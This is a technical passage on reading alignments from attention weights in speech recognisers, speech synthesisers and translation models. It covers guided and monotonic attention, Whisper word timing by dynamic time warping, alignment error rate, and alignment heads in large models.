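The difference was much larger on long recordings, which Chorowski and colleagues made by joining up to 15 utterances. They made the decoder produce the correct phonemes and examined its attention. The content-only network matched about the first 40 phonemes to the right frames, then jumped to the end of the recording and cycled over the last ten. They concluded that it had learned to track its approximate position in the recording, which works only up to the lengths seen in training. This resembles the position matching in the letters-to-numbers networks. The location-aware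 networks still had an error rate of about 20% on recordings of up to 11 utterances, but only with a window that restricted attention to frames near the previous position.

A sharper diagonal did not help on short utterances. Keeping only the frame with the highest weight raised the location-aware network's error rate from 18.0% to 22.3%. Replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that flattens the weights lowered the error rate from 18.0% to 17.6%.

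It was less clear whether recognisers need location-aware scores at all. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) describes a recogniser with content-only attention that wrote "seven" all three times a speaker said it. That is a single example, and three repeats are a much easier test than several joined utterances.

### A penalty on weights far from the diagonal

Tachibana, Uenoyama and Aihara (2017), in *Efficiently Trainable Text-to-Speech System Based on Deep Convolutional Networks with Guided Attention*, had a different problem. They wanted to train a synthesiser overnight on a gaming PC, but attention is slow to learn. They added a second loss, the guided attention loss, which is lower when the weights are near the diagonal. With $S$ output frames and $T$ characters, it is

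$$L_{\text{att}}=\frac{1}{ST}\sum_{s,t}\alpha_{st}\left[1-\exp\left(-\frac{(t/T-s/S)^2}{2g^2}\right)\right],\qquad g=0.2$$

The term in brackets is the penalty per unit of attention weight. Halfway through the speech, it is 0 for the middle character, 0.12 for a character a tenth of the text away, 0.39 for one a fifth of the text away, and 0.96 at the end of the text. Small departures, such as those due to a pause or a slowly spoken word, are therefore penalized only slightly.

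With this loss, attention was roughly correct after about 5,000 training steps, including on new sentences. Without it, attention began to improve only after about 10,000 steps and took about 50,000 to become roughly correct, and even then the matrix was vague. This is probably because the loss guides attention from the first step, before the network has learned which characters go with which sounds.

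These results concern training time rather than the quality of the finished speech. Tachibana and colleagues compared the two versions by their attention matrices and used a listening test to compare whole systems.

They also added a rule for synthesis. If the character with the highest weight is more than one place behind the previous step's character or more than three places ahead of it, the system ignores the computed weights and puts all the weight on the next character. They found that this sometimes prevented skipped and repeated words. An attention matrix recorded with this rule in place will look nearly diagonal whatever scores the network computes.

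### Attention that can only move forward

Softmax attention needs every encoder state before it can produce the first output, so a recogniser that uses it can't transcribe speech while someone is still talking. *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments* (Raffel, Luong and colleagues, 2017) solves this with monotonic attention, which never moves backward through the input. At each output, the decoder starts from the input position where it last stopped. It computes the probability of stopping there from a score $a_{st}$, as $p_{st}=\sigma(a_{st})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. If it doesn't stop, it moves one position to the right and repeats. When it stops, the encoder state at that position becomes the context vector.

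A network can't learn from such all-or-nothing choices by ordinary gradient training, so Raffel and colleagues trained it on the probability of each outcome:

$$\alpha_{st}=p_{st}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\alpha_{s-1,k}\prod_{l=k}^{t-1}(1-p_{sl})$$

Each term of the sum is the probability that the decoder stopped at position $k$ for the previous output and has since passed every position from $k$ to $t-1$. Multiplying the sum by $p_{st}$ gives the probability that the decoder stops at $t$.

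Suppose an input has four positions and the previous output stopped at position 2. If the stopping probabilities at positions 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, the weights at those positions are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09. Position 1 gets exactly zero, whatever its state contains. The weights add up to 0.91, not to 1 as softmax weights do, because there is a 9% chance that the decoder passes position 4 without stopping. After training, the decoder stops at the first position with a stopping probability above 0.5, which is position 3 here.

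On recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, the word error rate was 17.4% with this attention and 16.0% with softmax attention in an otherwise identical network. The increase is fairly small, given that this attention lets the recogniser transcribe speech as it arrives.

### What a broken diagonal sounds like

A speech synthesiser's attention matrix can show where the speech went wrong. *Initial investigation of an encoder-decoder end-to-end TTS framework* (2019) links skipping to a break in the diagonal, repetition to backward jumps, and muffled speech to rows of weights without a sharp peak. The table also includes stalling, which later detectors check for.

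| Movement of the largest weight from frame to frame | Likely fault in the speech |
|---|---|
| Jumps ahead over several text positions | Skipped words |
| Returns to earlier text | Repeated words |
| Stays at one text position for too long | A stall, such as a drawn-out sound or invented speech |
| No clear largest weight | Muffled speech |

A stall appears as a vertical line when the rows are output frames. Many synthesis papers put output time on the horizontal axis, so a stall appears there as a horizontal line.

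*Deep Voice 3* (2017) lists repeated words, skipped words and mispronunciations as the typical errors of attention-based synthesisers. *Glow-TTS* (2020) reports that Deep Voice 3 made 12 repeats, 15 skips and 10 mispronunciations on 100 test sentences when its attention was unrestricted. The counts fell to 1, 3 and 4 when a window kept attention near the expected position during synthesis. Since the window changed only where the system could attend, wrong attention must have caused many of the errors.

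*Review of end-to-end speech synthesis technology based on deep learning* (2021) distinguishes two requirements for attention. It must never go back, which prevents repeats, and it must cover every text token, which prevents skips. Monotonic attention meets the first requirement but can still skip several positions at once. According to *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (2021), a stepwise version meets both.

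Another option is to leave content out of the attention scores. Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Location-Relative Attention Mechanisms For Robust Long-Form Speech Synthesis*, found that alignment failed more often on text unlike the training data. They replaced the comparison of queries and keys with mechanisms that compute each move relative to the previous position, and these worked on very long utterances. Such a system does not use the content of the text to place attention, so a diagonal is not evidence that the network matched sounds to letters by comparing them.

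Good attention does not guarantee good speech either. The 2019 study used attention that could only move forward in hard steps, which made the usual skips and repeats impossible. The system still drew out some vowels, and it sometimes produced the wrong phonemes when the path through the text looked acceptable.

### Alignment heads in recent synthesisers

Many synthesisers from 2025 and 2026 are decoder-only transformers that process the text and the speech tokens (short codes for stretches of sound) in one sequence. In these models, the match between text and sound appears in the self-attention of a few heads.

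In CosyVoice2, a model with 24 layers of 14 heads, these alignment heads are mainly in layers 8 and 9. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating stability hallucinations in LLM-based TTS models via attention guidance*, scored each head by finding the forward path with the most weight through its matrix, then dividing that path's weight by the total weight on the text. On 400 difficult sentences, the average score of the best five heads correlated with the word error rate at 0.638. They don't state the sign, but presumably higher scores went with fewer errors. That correlation accounts for about 41% of the variation in errors, so the matrix is a useful but incomplete guide to which sentences went wrong.

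They then retrained the model with half the heads in those two layers restricted to the text. The restriction alone did not lower the word error rate on difficult text, which was 13.9% compared with 13.6% before. Adding a loss that rewards attention weight along the best forward path lowered the rate to 11.5%. A third version learned to predict how far through the text it was and which text token it was speaking, with paths from the original model's attention as the token labels. Its error rate was 10.0%.

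A diagonal can be sharpened too much. Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026), in *AlignDPO*, trained a synthesiser with 336 heads, of which only three had a clear text-to-sound diagonal. They tested several versions on 706 sentences and counted a sentence as faulty if an automatic detector found skipped, repeated or invented words.

| Training | Spread of weight in the three heads | Faulty sentences |
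|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.01 | 29.75% |
| Further training with a strong diagonal loss | 0.08 | 28.61% |
| Training on preferred samples | 0.84 | 15.01% |
| Training on preferred samples with a weak diagonal loss | 0.48 | 11.33% |

The spread is the average entropy of a row. A value of 1.01 corresponds roughly to equal weights on 2.7 text positions, and 0.08 to nearly all the weight on one. The strong loss made the diagonal extremely sharp but barely reduced the faults. Zhou and colleagues call that model "confidently misaligned" because its weights were concentrated but often on the wrong text. The share of faulty sentences was more closely related to the total probability of all forward paths through the matrix than to the spread. Only about half of the detector's detections were correct, but human checks of three models ranked them in the same order as the detector did. These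 checks did not include the model with the strong loss.

An attention matrix also depends on the speech used to record it. When Zhou and colleagues fed the same recorded sentence to the first and third models, the two matrices were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.999, even though the third model produced half as many faulty sentences. The benefit of preference training appeared in the matrices only when the models generated their own speech. A clean diagonal on a correct recording therefore does not show that a synthesiser will stay aligned with the text when it generates speech itself.

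In *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) used alignment heads to detect faults during generation. They found heads in Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2 that follow the text even though no loss term trains them to do so. Their detector divides the text into equal bins and counts how many speech tokens attend to each. If attention moves past a bin that received far fewer tokens than the bins before it, the detector reports a skip. If attention stays in one place for much longer than usual, it reports a hallucination, a long run of wrong or invented words. The system then returns to where the fault began and regenerates that part with a new random seed, temporarily confining attention to the expected text.

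They generated each prompt ten times. For prompts of at least 1,500 words, the word error rate of the worst attempt fell from 35.2% to 3.4% with the smaller Qwen3-TTS model. Some of that gain may come from the new random seed. *Attention-Constrained Inference for Robust Decoder-Only Text-to-Speech* (2024) describes an earlier method that tests the effect of attention more cleanly, because it restricts where the chosen heads attend at every step and never restarts. It lowered the same error rate to 11.5%, so where these heads attend clearly affects the speech. But it raised the worst-attempt error rate on prompts under 500 words from 5.4% to 6.0%, and neither method fixed VoxCPM2's failures on its longest prompts. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's limited coherence over long texts rather than to missed detections.

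*TED-TTS* (2026) estimates the current text position from attention heads during synthesis and allows the estimate to move only forward. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) uses a small attention network to line up text and sound during training, with a loss that favours forward movement. It discards this network before synthesis, so there is no such attention matrix to inspect at that stage.

### Finding word times with dynamic time warping

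A recogniser's attention weights can also show when each word was spoken. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper has an encoder state for every 20 milliseconds of sound, so each column of its cross-attention matrix corresponds to a time. To time the words, OpenAI's program normalises the weights of selected heads, then replaces each value with the median of seven neighbouring frames to remove isolated spikes. It then averages the heads and finds the forward path through the result with the highest total weight.

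The search for the path is called dynamic time warping. It starts at the first token and first frame and ends at the last token and last frame. At each step, it can move to the next frame, the next token, or both. If $\bar\alpha_{st}$ is the average weight after smoothing, the lowest total cost of reaching token $s$ at frame $t$ is

$$Q_{st}=\min\left(Q_{s-1,t},\;Q_{s,t-1},\;Q_{s-1,t-1}\right)-\bar\alpha_{st}$$

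Because of the minus sign, a larger weight adds less to a path's total. The table shows an example with three tokens and five frames, leaving out the normalisation. Each cell gives the weight, followed by the running total in brackets. Bold cells are on the path with the lowest total.

| Token | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.6 (−0.6)** | **0.3 (−0.9)** | 0.1 (−1.0) | 0.0 (−1.0) | 0.0 (−1.0) |
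| B | 0.0 (−0.6) | **0.2 (−1.1)** | **0.3 (−1.4)** | **0.1 (−1.5)** | 0.4 (−1.9) |
| C | 0.0 (−0.6) | 0.0 (−1.1) | 0.0 (−1.4) | **0.6 (−2.1)** | **0.4 (−2.5)** |

For example, the three cells that lead to token B at frame 3 have costs of −1.0 (above), −1.1 (left) and −0.9 (above left). The program subtracts the weight of 0.3 from the lowest cost, −1.1, to get −1.4. After filling in the table, it starts at the bottom right and traces its choices back to the top left. The path enters the rows of A, B and C at frames 1, 2 and 4, so with 20-millisecond frames the tokens start at 0, 20 and 60 milliseconds.

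Taking the largest weight in each row would have put B at frame 5 and C at frame 4, in the wrong order. The path avoids this because going through B's weight at frame 5 would mean missing C's larger weight at frame 4. But dynamic time warping returns a forward path for any matrix, even one with random weights, so the order of the resulting times is not evidence that the weights themselves run forward.

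### Choosing heads and measuring the times

The accuracy of the times depends heavily on which heads go into the average. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, tested the 384 cross-attention heads of Whisper's medium-sized model. They gave each head's matrix, with $K$ tokens and $T$ frames, the score

$$\sum_{s=1}^{K}\sqrt{\sum_{t}\alpha_{st}^2}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\sum_{s}\alpha_{st}^2}$$

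The first sum is high when each token puts its weight on few frames, and the second is higher when the weight on a frame comes from few tokens. For each utterance, they averaged the ten heads with the highest scores. They also fed the finished transcript back into the decoder one character at a time, because Whisper's usual tokens are often whole words and give blurrier matrices.

The next table gives results on TIMIT. F1 combines the share of predicted word endings that are correct with the share of true endings found, on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted ending counts as correct if the word matches and the ending is within 50 milliseconds of the true one.

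| Heads | Tokens | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's fixed set | Usual | 41.2 |
| All heads in the upper half of the decoder | Usual | 64.0 |
| All 384 heads | Characters | 42.4 |
| Highest-scoring head | Characters | 35.2 |
| Ten highest-scoring heads | Characters | 80.7 |
| Best head for each utterance, chosen using the true times | Characters | 90.4 |

The last row is close to the 91.0 of the Montreal Forced Aligner, a program that matches known transcripts to recordings using a pronunciation dictionary. This shows that some heads contain accurate timing. But picking the best of 384 heads is not a usable method because it requires the answer in advance, and this hindsight makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The highest-scoring head was never the best, and on its own it did worse than averaging all the heads. As in the synthesiser of Zhou and colleagues, attention weights can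 be concentrated in the wrong place.

Yeh and colleagues also compared their method with CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper trained with a loss that pushes attention towards the true word times. On TIMIT, they got more accurate times from ordinary Whisper, with an F1 of 83.3 against 74.0 on the same transcripts. On recordings of meetings, the two were nearly equal. Once they had chosen the right heads, the diagonal that ordinary Whisper learned without that loss was at least as accurate as CrisperWhisper's.

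The width of a column, meaning the time between encoder states, also limits timing accuracy. Canary has one encoder state for every 80 milliseconds, and its F1 was only 63.8 with the best head for each utterance. The F1 rose to 84.1 when Yeh and colleagues allowed errors of up to 100 milliseconds.

In *Where Words Begin and End*, Zolkepli (2026) trained Whisper to write the start and end times of each word as tokens, so the times don't have to be read from attention. On TIMIT, the average error at word boundaries was 11.6 milliseconds, compared with 18.2 for the best published system. For comparison, four people who marked word boundaries in recorded conversations differed by 26 milliseconds on average. The trained model was also more precise than the Montreal Forced Aligner in every English test, whereas the attention-based times of Yeh and colleagues were less accurate than the aligner's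 on TIMIT. Reading word times from attention weights is therefore convenient, because it needs no extra training, but it is not the most precise method.

### Forced and unforced diagonals

A network whose design forces a diagonal may have to move information between positions. Raffel and colleagues also tried monotonic attention on tasks in which input and output order differ. One network wrote a headline from the first sentence of a news story. Its monotonic path matched the output word "funds" with the input word "in". The network also output "bird" twice, and the path matched the second one with "flu". Raffel and colleagues suggest that the encoder had reordered the words, so that the state at "in" held what the decoder needed for "funds". The headline was sensible, but the path would be wrong for several words if read as a word alignment.

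Their English-Vietnamese translation network instead attended late. For "a huge famine", which has a different word order in Vietnamese, it attended at "famine", when the encoder had read the whole phrase. The network's BLEU score was 23.0, compared with 23.3 for softmax attention. A network can therefore translate almost as well with attention that never moves backward, so a forward path is weak evidence that the two languages have the same word order.

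The devices differ in how much of the alignment they leave for the network to learn. Monotonic attention fixes the direction of the line, but the network learns its pace, so the row at which the line reaches each word is still informative. A guided attention loss makes a rough diagonal likely from the start, so a reader can learn much about the network only from details such as a pause. Location-aware scores make steady movement easier to learn without requiring it, so a forward line is better evidence of what the network has learned than it is with the other two.

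A diagonal that develops without being imposed is stronger evidence that the match is useful to the network. In *LLaDA-TTS* (2026), a synthesiser that fills in masked speech tokens, two of the six heads shown from one layer developed a clear diagonal. The times given by the diagonal differed from those of a separate alignment program by about 52 milliseconds on average. This was less than half the error of spacing the text evenly over the speech, which would also produce a diagonal. Researchers usually pick such heads because they look diagonal, so the pattern needs to be checked on other sentences. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues found that it held across different texts and speakers in Qwen3-TTS.

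Even then, the diagonal connects output tokens to encoder states, which may not hold information from the same moment in the recording. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension*, found that a recogniser's cross-attention sometimes ran backwards, from the end of the recording to the beginning. The encoder had reversed the order of the frames, so the state in the last column held information from the start of the recording, and the decoder still transcribed the speech in the right order. Word times read from those columns would be wrong. Finding the audio that the model relied on requires tracing the output back through the encoder to the sound.

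## Reading word alignments from translation models

Designers of speech recognisers can assume that sound and text run in the same order, but a translation may put words in a different order from the source. Finding out which words match therefore means reading the word alignment from the attention weights and checking it against alignments that people have marked. Neural translators don't need word alignments to translate, but other programs do. For example, if a phrase on a German web page is a hyperlink, a program has to find the English words that should carry the link.

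### From weights to links

The usual rule links each output word to the input position with the largest weight in its row:

$$\hat t(s)=\arg\max_t\,\alpha_{st}$$

Linking each output word to the input word with the largest weight discards most of the information in that row of the attention matrix. Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give the same link as weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The rule also gives every output word exactly one link, even if the word has no counterpart in the input or translates two input words together.

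Many translation models split words into pieces, so researchers must convert links between pieces into links between words. Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, link two words if the network links any piece of one to any piece of the other. The links that people mark by hand belong to one particular translation, so researchers feed that reference translation to the decoder word by word, even where the network would have chosen other words.

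Researchers often train a second network to translate in the opposite direction and merge the two sets of links, a step called symmetrising. A common method keeps the links that both networks give and adds neighbouring links that only one gives. Merging can hide poor attention. In a large German-English network that Garg and colleagues trained, only 32% of the links from attention were correct. After merging, 94% were correct, but the merged set contained only about 30% of the links it should have. Unless noted otherwise, the attention error rates below are for one direction, without merging.

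### Alignment error rate

Franz Josef Och and Hermann Ney introduced the standard measure, alignment error rate (AER), in 2000. Annotators mark each link as sure or, if it is ambiguous, as possible. Let $S$ be the set of sure links, $P$ the set of all sure and possible links, and $A$ the set of links to be judged. Then

$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

where the bars count the links in a set. As an example, suppose the German sentence "Ich sah das Haus" has the reference translation "I have seen the house".

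| English word | Human link | Link from attention |
|---|---|---|
| I | Ich (sure) | Ich |
| have | sah (possible) | sah |
| seen | sah (sure) | sah |
| the | das (sure) | Haus |
| house | Haus (sure) | Haus |

Attention gives five links. Three of them are among the four sure links, and four are either sure or possible, so the error rate is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or 22%. If attention had linked "have" to "Ich", the rate would be 33%. A program that gave the four sure links would score 0%, with or without the possible link.

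Most of the German-English results below come from the same 508 sentence pairs from the European Parliament, but they are only roughly comparable because researchers train on different data and split words differently. The usual baseline is GIZA++, a statistical aligner based on the IBM models. It starts with Model 1 and adds models that account for how many words each word translates into and how far each link lies from the previous one. After merging, its error rate on the 508 pairs is 31% in one study and about 19% in several others, so results are best compared within a single study.

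### Recurrent translators

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention of six recurrent translation models with word links from fast-align, a statistical aligner. In five of the models, the input word with the largest attention weight matched fast-align's choice for 72% to 78% of output words. In the German-to-English model, they matched for only 14.9%. In the example sentence the paper shows, every attention link is off by one position, yet the translation is good.

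Koehn and Knowles had no explanation for the shift. It can't be due to the two languages alone, because the English-to-German model's alignments matched fast-align's 77.2% of the time. A shift doesn't necessarily harm the translation, since a recurrent encoder's state at one word also contains information about the words beside it. The network may have learned to take each word's information from a neighbouring state.

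In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) asked whether attention that differs from human links is always wrong. They trained two German-to-English LSTM translation models. The model with plain dot-product attention had an alignment error rate of 60%. The other model, which also fed the result of each attention step into the next, translated better and had an error rate of 37%, compared with 31% for merged links from GIZA++. But when they looked at different kinds of words, closer agreement with human links did not always go with better translation.

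| Output word | Attention weight on the linked input words |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 73% |
| Nouns | 68% |
| Adjectives | 66% |
| Verbs | 49% |
| Pronouns | 45% |
| Particles, such as "off" and "up" | 36% |
| All words | 54% |

People linked an average of 1.2 input words to each verb and 1.1 to each noun, so the number of links doesn't explain why the network puts less weight on a verb's linked words. The rest of a verb's weight went mostly to adverbs, punctuation, auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. The better network nevertheless predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, and its accuracy on a verb was only weakly related to how closely its attention followed the human links.

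Ghader and Monz conclude that the network needs those other words to translate a verb. This is plausible, because the right form of a verb depends on its subject and the right sense often depends on its object. However, they did not test this by changing the network. Verbs may also be easier to predict from the words the network has already produced, in which case the exact attention weights would matter less.

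### Why transformers looked so poor

Most of a transformer's cross-attention layers align words poorly. Li, Li and colleagues reported in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that attention "may almost fail" to capture word alignment in networks with several such layers. They combined the heads in each layer of a six-layer German-to-English transformer and took the largest weight in each row as a link. The error rate was 54.0% for the best layer and 94.0% for the worst.

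The baseline ignored the network and linked each output word to the input word it was most strongly associated with in the training data. Its error rate was 53.0%, slightly better than the best layer's. For Chinese to English, the best layer beat the baseline, with an error rate of 45.2% against 65.7%. A German-to-English transformer with only one layer had an error rate of 48.6%, so extra layers had made the links harder to read.

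Li and colleagues blanked out one input word at a time and linked each output word to the input word whose absence lowered its probability most. The resulting German-English alignments had an error rate of 42.8%, so the predictions depended on the right input words more often than the attention weights suggested.

### Reading one step later

In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) traced much of the alignment error to the decoding step at which researchers read the weights. The decoder computes row $s$ before it predicts word $s$, so the row can't depend on that word.

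"Gestern kam er", for instance, could become "Yesterday he came" or "He came yesterday". Row 1 of the attention matrix is the same for both translations, because the decoder has received only a start marker when it computes that row. But "Yesterday" should link to "Gestern" and "He" should link to "er", so linking the first word to the position with the largest weight is wrong for at least one of the translations.

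One step later, word $s$ is the decoder's input. Chen and colleagues take its link from that row instead:

$$\hat t(s)=\arg\max_t\,\alpha_{s+1,t}$$

They also trained small networks to recover words from the decoder states, to check which word each state represents. These networks recovered the word just read more than 98% of the time in every layer, but recovered the word about to be predicted at most 83.5% of the time, and had particular difficulty with it in the lower layers. Comparing a lower-layer state with the encoder states therefore tends to find the source word that corresponds to the word just read.

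Results for each layer show the same division. The table gives German-English error rates for two six-layer transformers that Garg and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trained on the same amount of text. Word $s$ is the word being predicted at the output step and the word just read at the input step. The output-step figures are for merged links, so only large differences between the columns matter.

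| Decoder layer | Output step, merged (Garg and colleagues) | Input step (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | 90.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 80.5% |
| 6 (top) | 56.3% | 81.5% |

The lower three layers match the word just read, and the upper three match the word about to be predicted. Early in training, layers 3 and 4 matched the word just read. Layer 4 later switched to the word about to be predicted, while layers 1 and 2 began to match the word just read.

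The step and layer therefore have to be chosen together. Chen and colleagues compared the usual choice, layer 5 at the output step, with layer 3 at the input step, which comes one step later. The second choice lowered the error rate from 33.3% to 20.9% for German to English and from 27.5% to 17.1% for French to English. Reading layer 5 at the input step would have made the German-English links far worse.

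A network that matches the word just read would also produce the shifted matrix that Koehn and Knowles reported, though neither study tests this explanation. The choice of step does not explain everything that Li and colleagues found. It could explain the poor links in their lowest layers, but their top two layers also gave poor links at the output step, where an upper layer should do well.

### Choosing layers and heads

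Averaging attention over all layers mixes weights that match different words. When Chen and colleagues did this at the input step, the error rate was 54.7% for German to English and 60.5% for French to English, about three times that of layer 3 alone. At the output step, the all-layer average had error rates of 40.9% and 32.4%. So a plot of attention averaged over a whole transformer can look disordered even when one layer aligns words well.

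No fixed rule identifies the best layer in every network. In the six-layer network of Garg and colleagues, layer 5 did well at the output step, with an error rate of 32.6% after merging. In a larger network of theirs, also with six decoder layers, the same choice gave an error rate of 54.8% after merging. Testing every layer against word links marked by people would show which one works best, but most language pairs have no such links.

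Chen and colleagues instead choose layers by measuring agreement between two networks that translate in opposite directions. They extract links from every layer of both networks, pair each layer of one network with each layer of the other, and compute the error rate of one set of links as if the other were the human links. With six layers in each network, this gives 36 comparisons. For German and English, disagreement was lowest between the third layers of the two networks, at 34.2%. Comparison with the human links confirmed that layer 3 was the best layer in both directions.

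Agreement between the two networks is a sensible way to choose between layers, but it doesn't guarantee that the links are right. If both networks had a layer that always put its weight on the diagonal, those layers would agree perfectly whenever the source and target sentences had the same length, whatever the words.

The choice of heads within a layer matters less consistently. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, gave more weight to heads whose value vectors had a larger effect on the predicted probability. This lowered the German-English error rate from 29.8% to 27.1% at the input step but made almost no difference at the output step, perhaps because heads in the upper layers are less specialised. Without this weighting, the error rate at the input step had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across training runs,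 so small differences between single networks are weak evidence.

### The comparison with GIZA++

Chen and colleagues describe their alignment links as comparable to those of GIZA++. This is true after merging, but mostly not for a single network. The table gives error rates for translation into English.

| Source language | Attention, output step | Attention, input step | GIZA++ | Attention, input step, merged | GIZA++, merged |
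|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 33.3% | 20.9% | 18.8% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| French | 27.5% | 17.1% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Romanian | 33.6% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Chinese | 36.9% | 28.1% | 19.6% | 20.2% | 18.5% |

For French, one network's attention has more than twice the error rate of GIZA++, but merging it with the attention of a second, separately trained network removes nearly all of the gap. GIZA++ has the advantage of reading both complete sentences before it links any words, while the decoder has only the part of the translation written so far. The merged figures are the relevant ones for someone who wants good links, but they overstate how well a single translator's attention captures them.

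Better links can improve translation. Chen and colleagues used attention to decide where a translation model should insert required dictionary terms. German-to-English BLEU was 32.3 without the dictionary, 33.7 with links from the output step and 34.3 with links from the input step.

### Training a network to align

A more direct way to get good links is to train attention to produce them. Garg and colleagues picked one cross-attention head in the second-highest decoder layer and added a term to the training loss:

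$$L=L_{\text{translation}}-\frac{\lambda}{S}\sum_{s,t}G_{st}\log\alpha_{st}$$

Here $S$ is the number of output tokens, and $G_{st}$ divides a total of 1 equally among the input tokens linked to output token $s$. With $\lambda$ set to 0.05, the term has only a small influence on training, and it does not constrain where the other heads attend. The links used as labels came either from the network's own merged attention or from GIZA++.

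An ordinary decoder can't use later words of the translation, because it could then copy the word it is supposed to predict. But those words help with alignment, so Garg and colleagues ran the decoder twice on each training sentence. They hid the later words when computing the translation loss and gave the decoder the whole translation when computing the alignment loss.

| German-to-English network | AER | BLEU |
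|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, average of the heads in the layer | 66.8% | 33.1 |
| One trained alignment head | 31.1% | 33.1 |
| Alignment head with the whole translation | 21.2% | 33.2 |
| The same, with GIZA++ links as labels | 17.5% | 33.1 |

GIZA++ scored 19.0%. The translator's error rate fell by almost 50 points while its translation quality stayed the same. This is good evidence that a translator can translate equally well whether or not a given part of its attention matches the word links that humans mark. In an English-to-German network with ordinary training, alignment was best after the fifth pass through the data and then got worse, so longer training doesn't reliably improve alignment.

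Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2020), in *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++*, trained an extra attention layer on top of an unchanged translation model. A normal decoder can predict a word from its own state even if its attention is on the wrong input words. The extra layer predicts each word from the context vector alone, so training pushes its attention weight onto the input words that identify the output word.

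Two further steps improved the links. The first was a loss that favours attention patterns in which neighbouring output words put their weight on the same or adjacent input words. Like the guided attention loss in speech synthesis, it builds some of the expected pattern into the result. The second step used gradient descent to adjust the attention scores separately for each sentence pair until the layer gave the known translation a high probability. The German-English error rate was 34.2% without either step. Training with the loss lowered it to 27.8%, and adjusting the scores, again with this loss, lowered it to 21.5%.

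Finally, Zenkel and colleagues used merged links of this kind to train a version of the layer that reads the whole translation. Its error rate for German to English was 16.0%, compared with 18.9% for GIZA++, and it also beat GIZA++ from English to French and from Romanian to English. It was the first neural aligner to beat GIZA++ consistently without learning from human links or the output of a statistical aligner.

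### Alignment in large language models

When a large language model translates, the source sentence is part of the prompt, so any word alignment has to come from self-attention. *Salute the Classic* (2024) averages attention over the 32 layers of a language model trained to translate. For the German sentence "Heute gehe ich in den Park", attention from all the English tokens tends to concentrate on "in", so the average gives no usable alignment.

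In *Token Alignment Heads*, however, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that every language model they studied had a small number of individual heads that map source tokens to target tokens. Largely the same heads did this for different language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses such heads to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. A recogniser transcribes the speech, and a Gemma 4 model drafts up to 16 more tokens of the translation. The system checks the draft from left to right and stops at the first token whose attention points too far beyond the source words received so far. For each language pair, it uses 8 of the model's 336 heads, selected using word links produced by GPT-5-mini.

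| Translation from English | Eight chosen heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |
| Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |

These figures give the share of tokens for which the largest weight on the source falls on the correct source token. They are not alignment error rates, so they can't be compared with the earlier tables. They also use only the part of each attention row that covers the source sentence, which received just 17% of the weight on 78 test prompts. Most of the rest fell on other parts of the prompt.

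The more accurate links made little difference to the finished system, and choosing heads mainly saved computation. In an English-to-German test, using all 336 heads instead of eight added about 0.1 seconds of delay, and the estimated translation quality was nearly the same (0.885 with all heads and 0.879 with eight).

Other studies identify heads by their effect on the output rather than by where they attend. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that some of the heads that matter for translation focus on source tokens. *Translation Heads* (2026) separates the heads that make a model write in the right language from those that preserve the meaning. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), removing heads that support translation also weakened two models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages tested. A head that is important for translation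 may therefore do something other than match words, or do several things.

### Matching a word and explaining it

Links from the input step are more accurate, but they can't show why the network chose a word. The decoder computes row $s+1$ only after it has received word $s$, so no weight in that row can have influenced the choice of word $s$. For this reason, Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that the input step shows how well the network can match a word it has been given, but reveals less about how the source affected its prediction. They therefore used the output step to study predictions, although its error rate was 47.7%, compared with 29.8% at the input step.

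Some of those errors may be accurate descriptions of what the network did. One of their German sentences contains "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen", which the reference translates as "ladies and gentlemen". A person would link "gentlemen" to "Kollegen". But when Ferrando and Costa-jussà added small random changes to the network's inputs, the probability of "gentlemen" depended heavily on the English words already written, especially "ladies". The human link is correct as a translation and incomplete as an explanation. (At the output step, most of the errors were links to the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence token, often for words that depend on the preceding text in this way.)

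Such words are common. Li and colleagues compared the effects of blanking out input words and earlier output words, and found that about 30% of output words depended more on an earlier output word. For these, the links found by blanking out input words had an error rate of 65.2%, compared with 33.9% for the rest. Fast-align also did worse on them, at 38.5% compared with 22.6%, so the words themselves are harder to align. The alignment error rate assumes that every output word comes from the input sentence, but many depend largely on earlier words in the translation.

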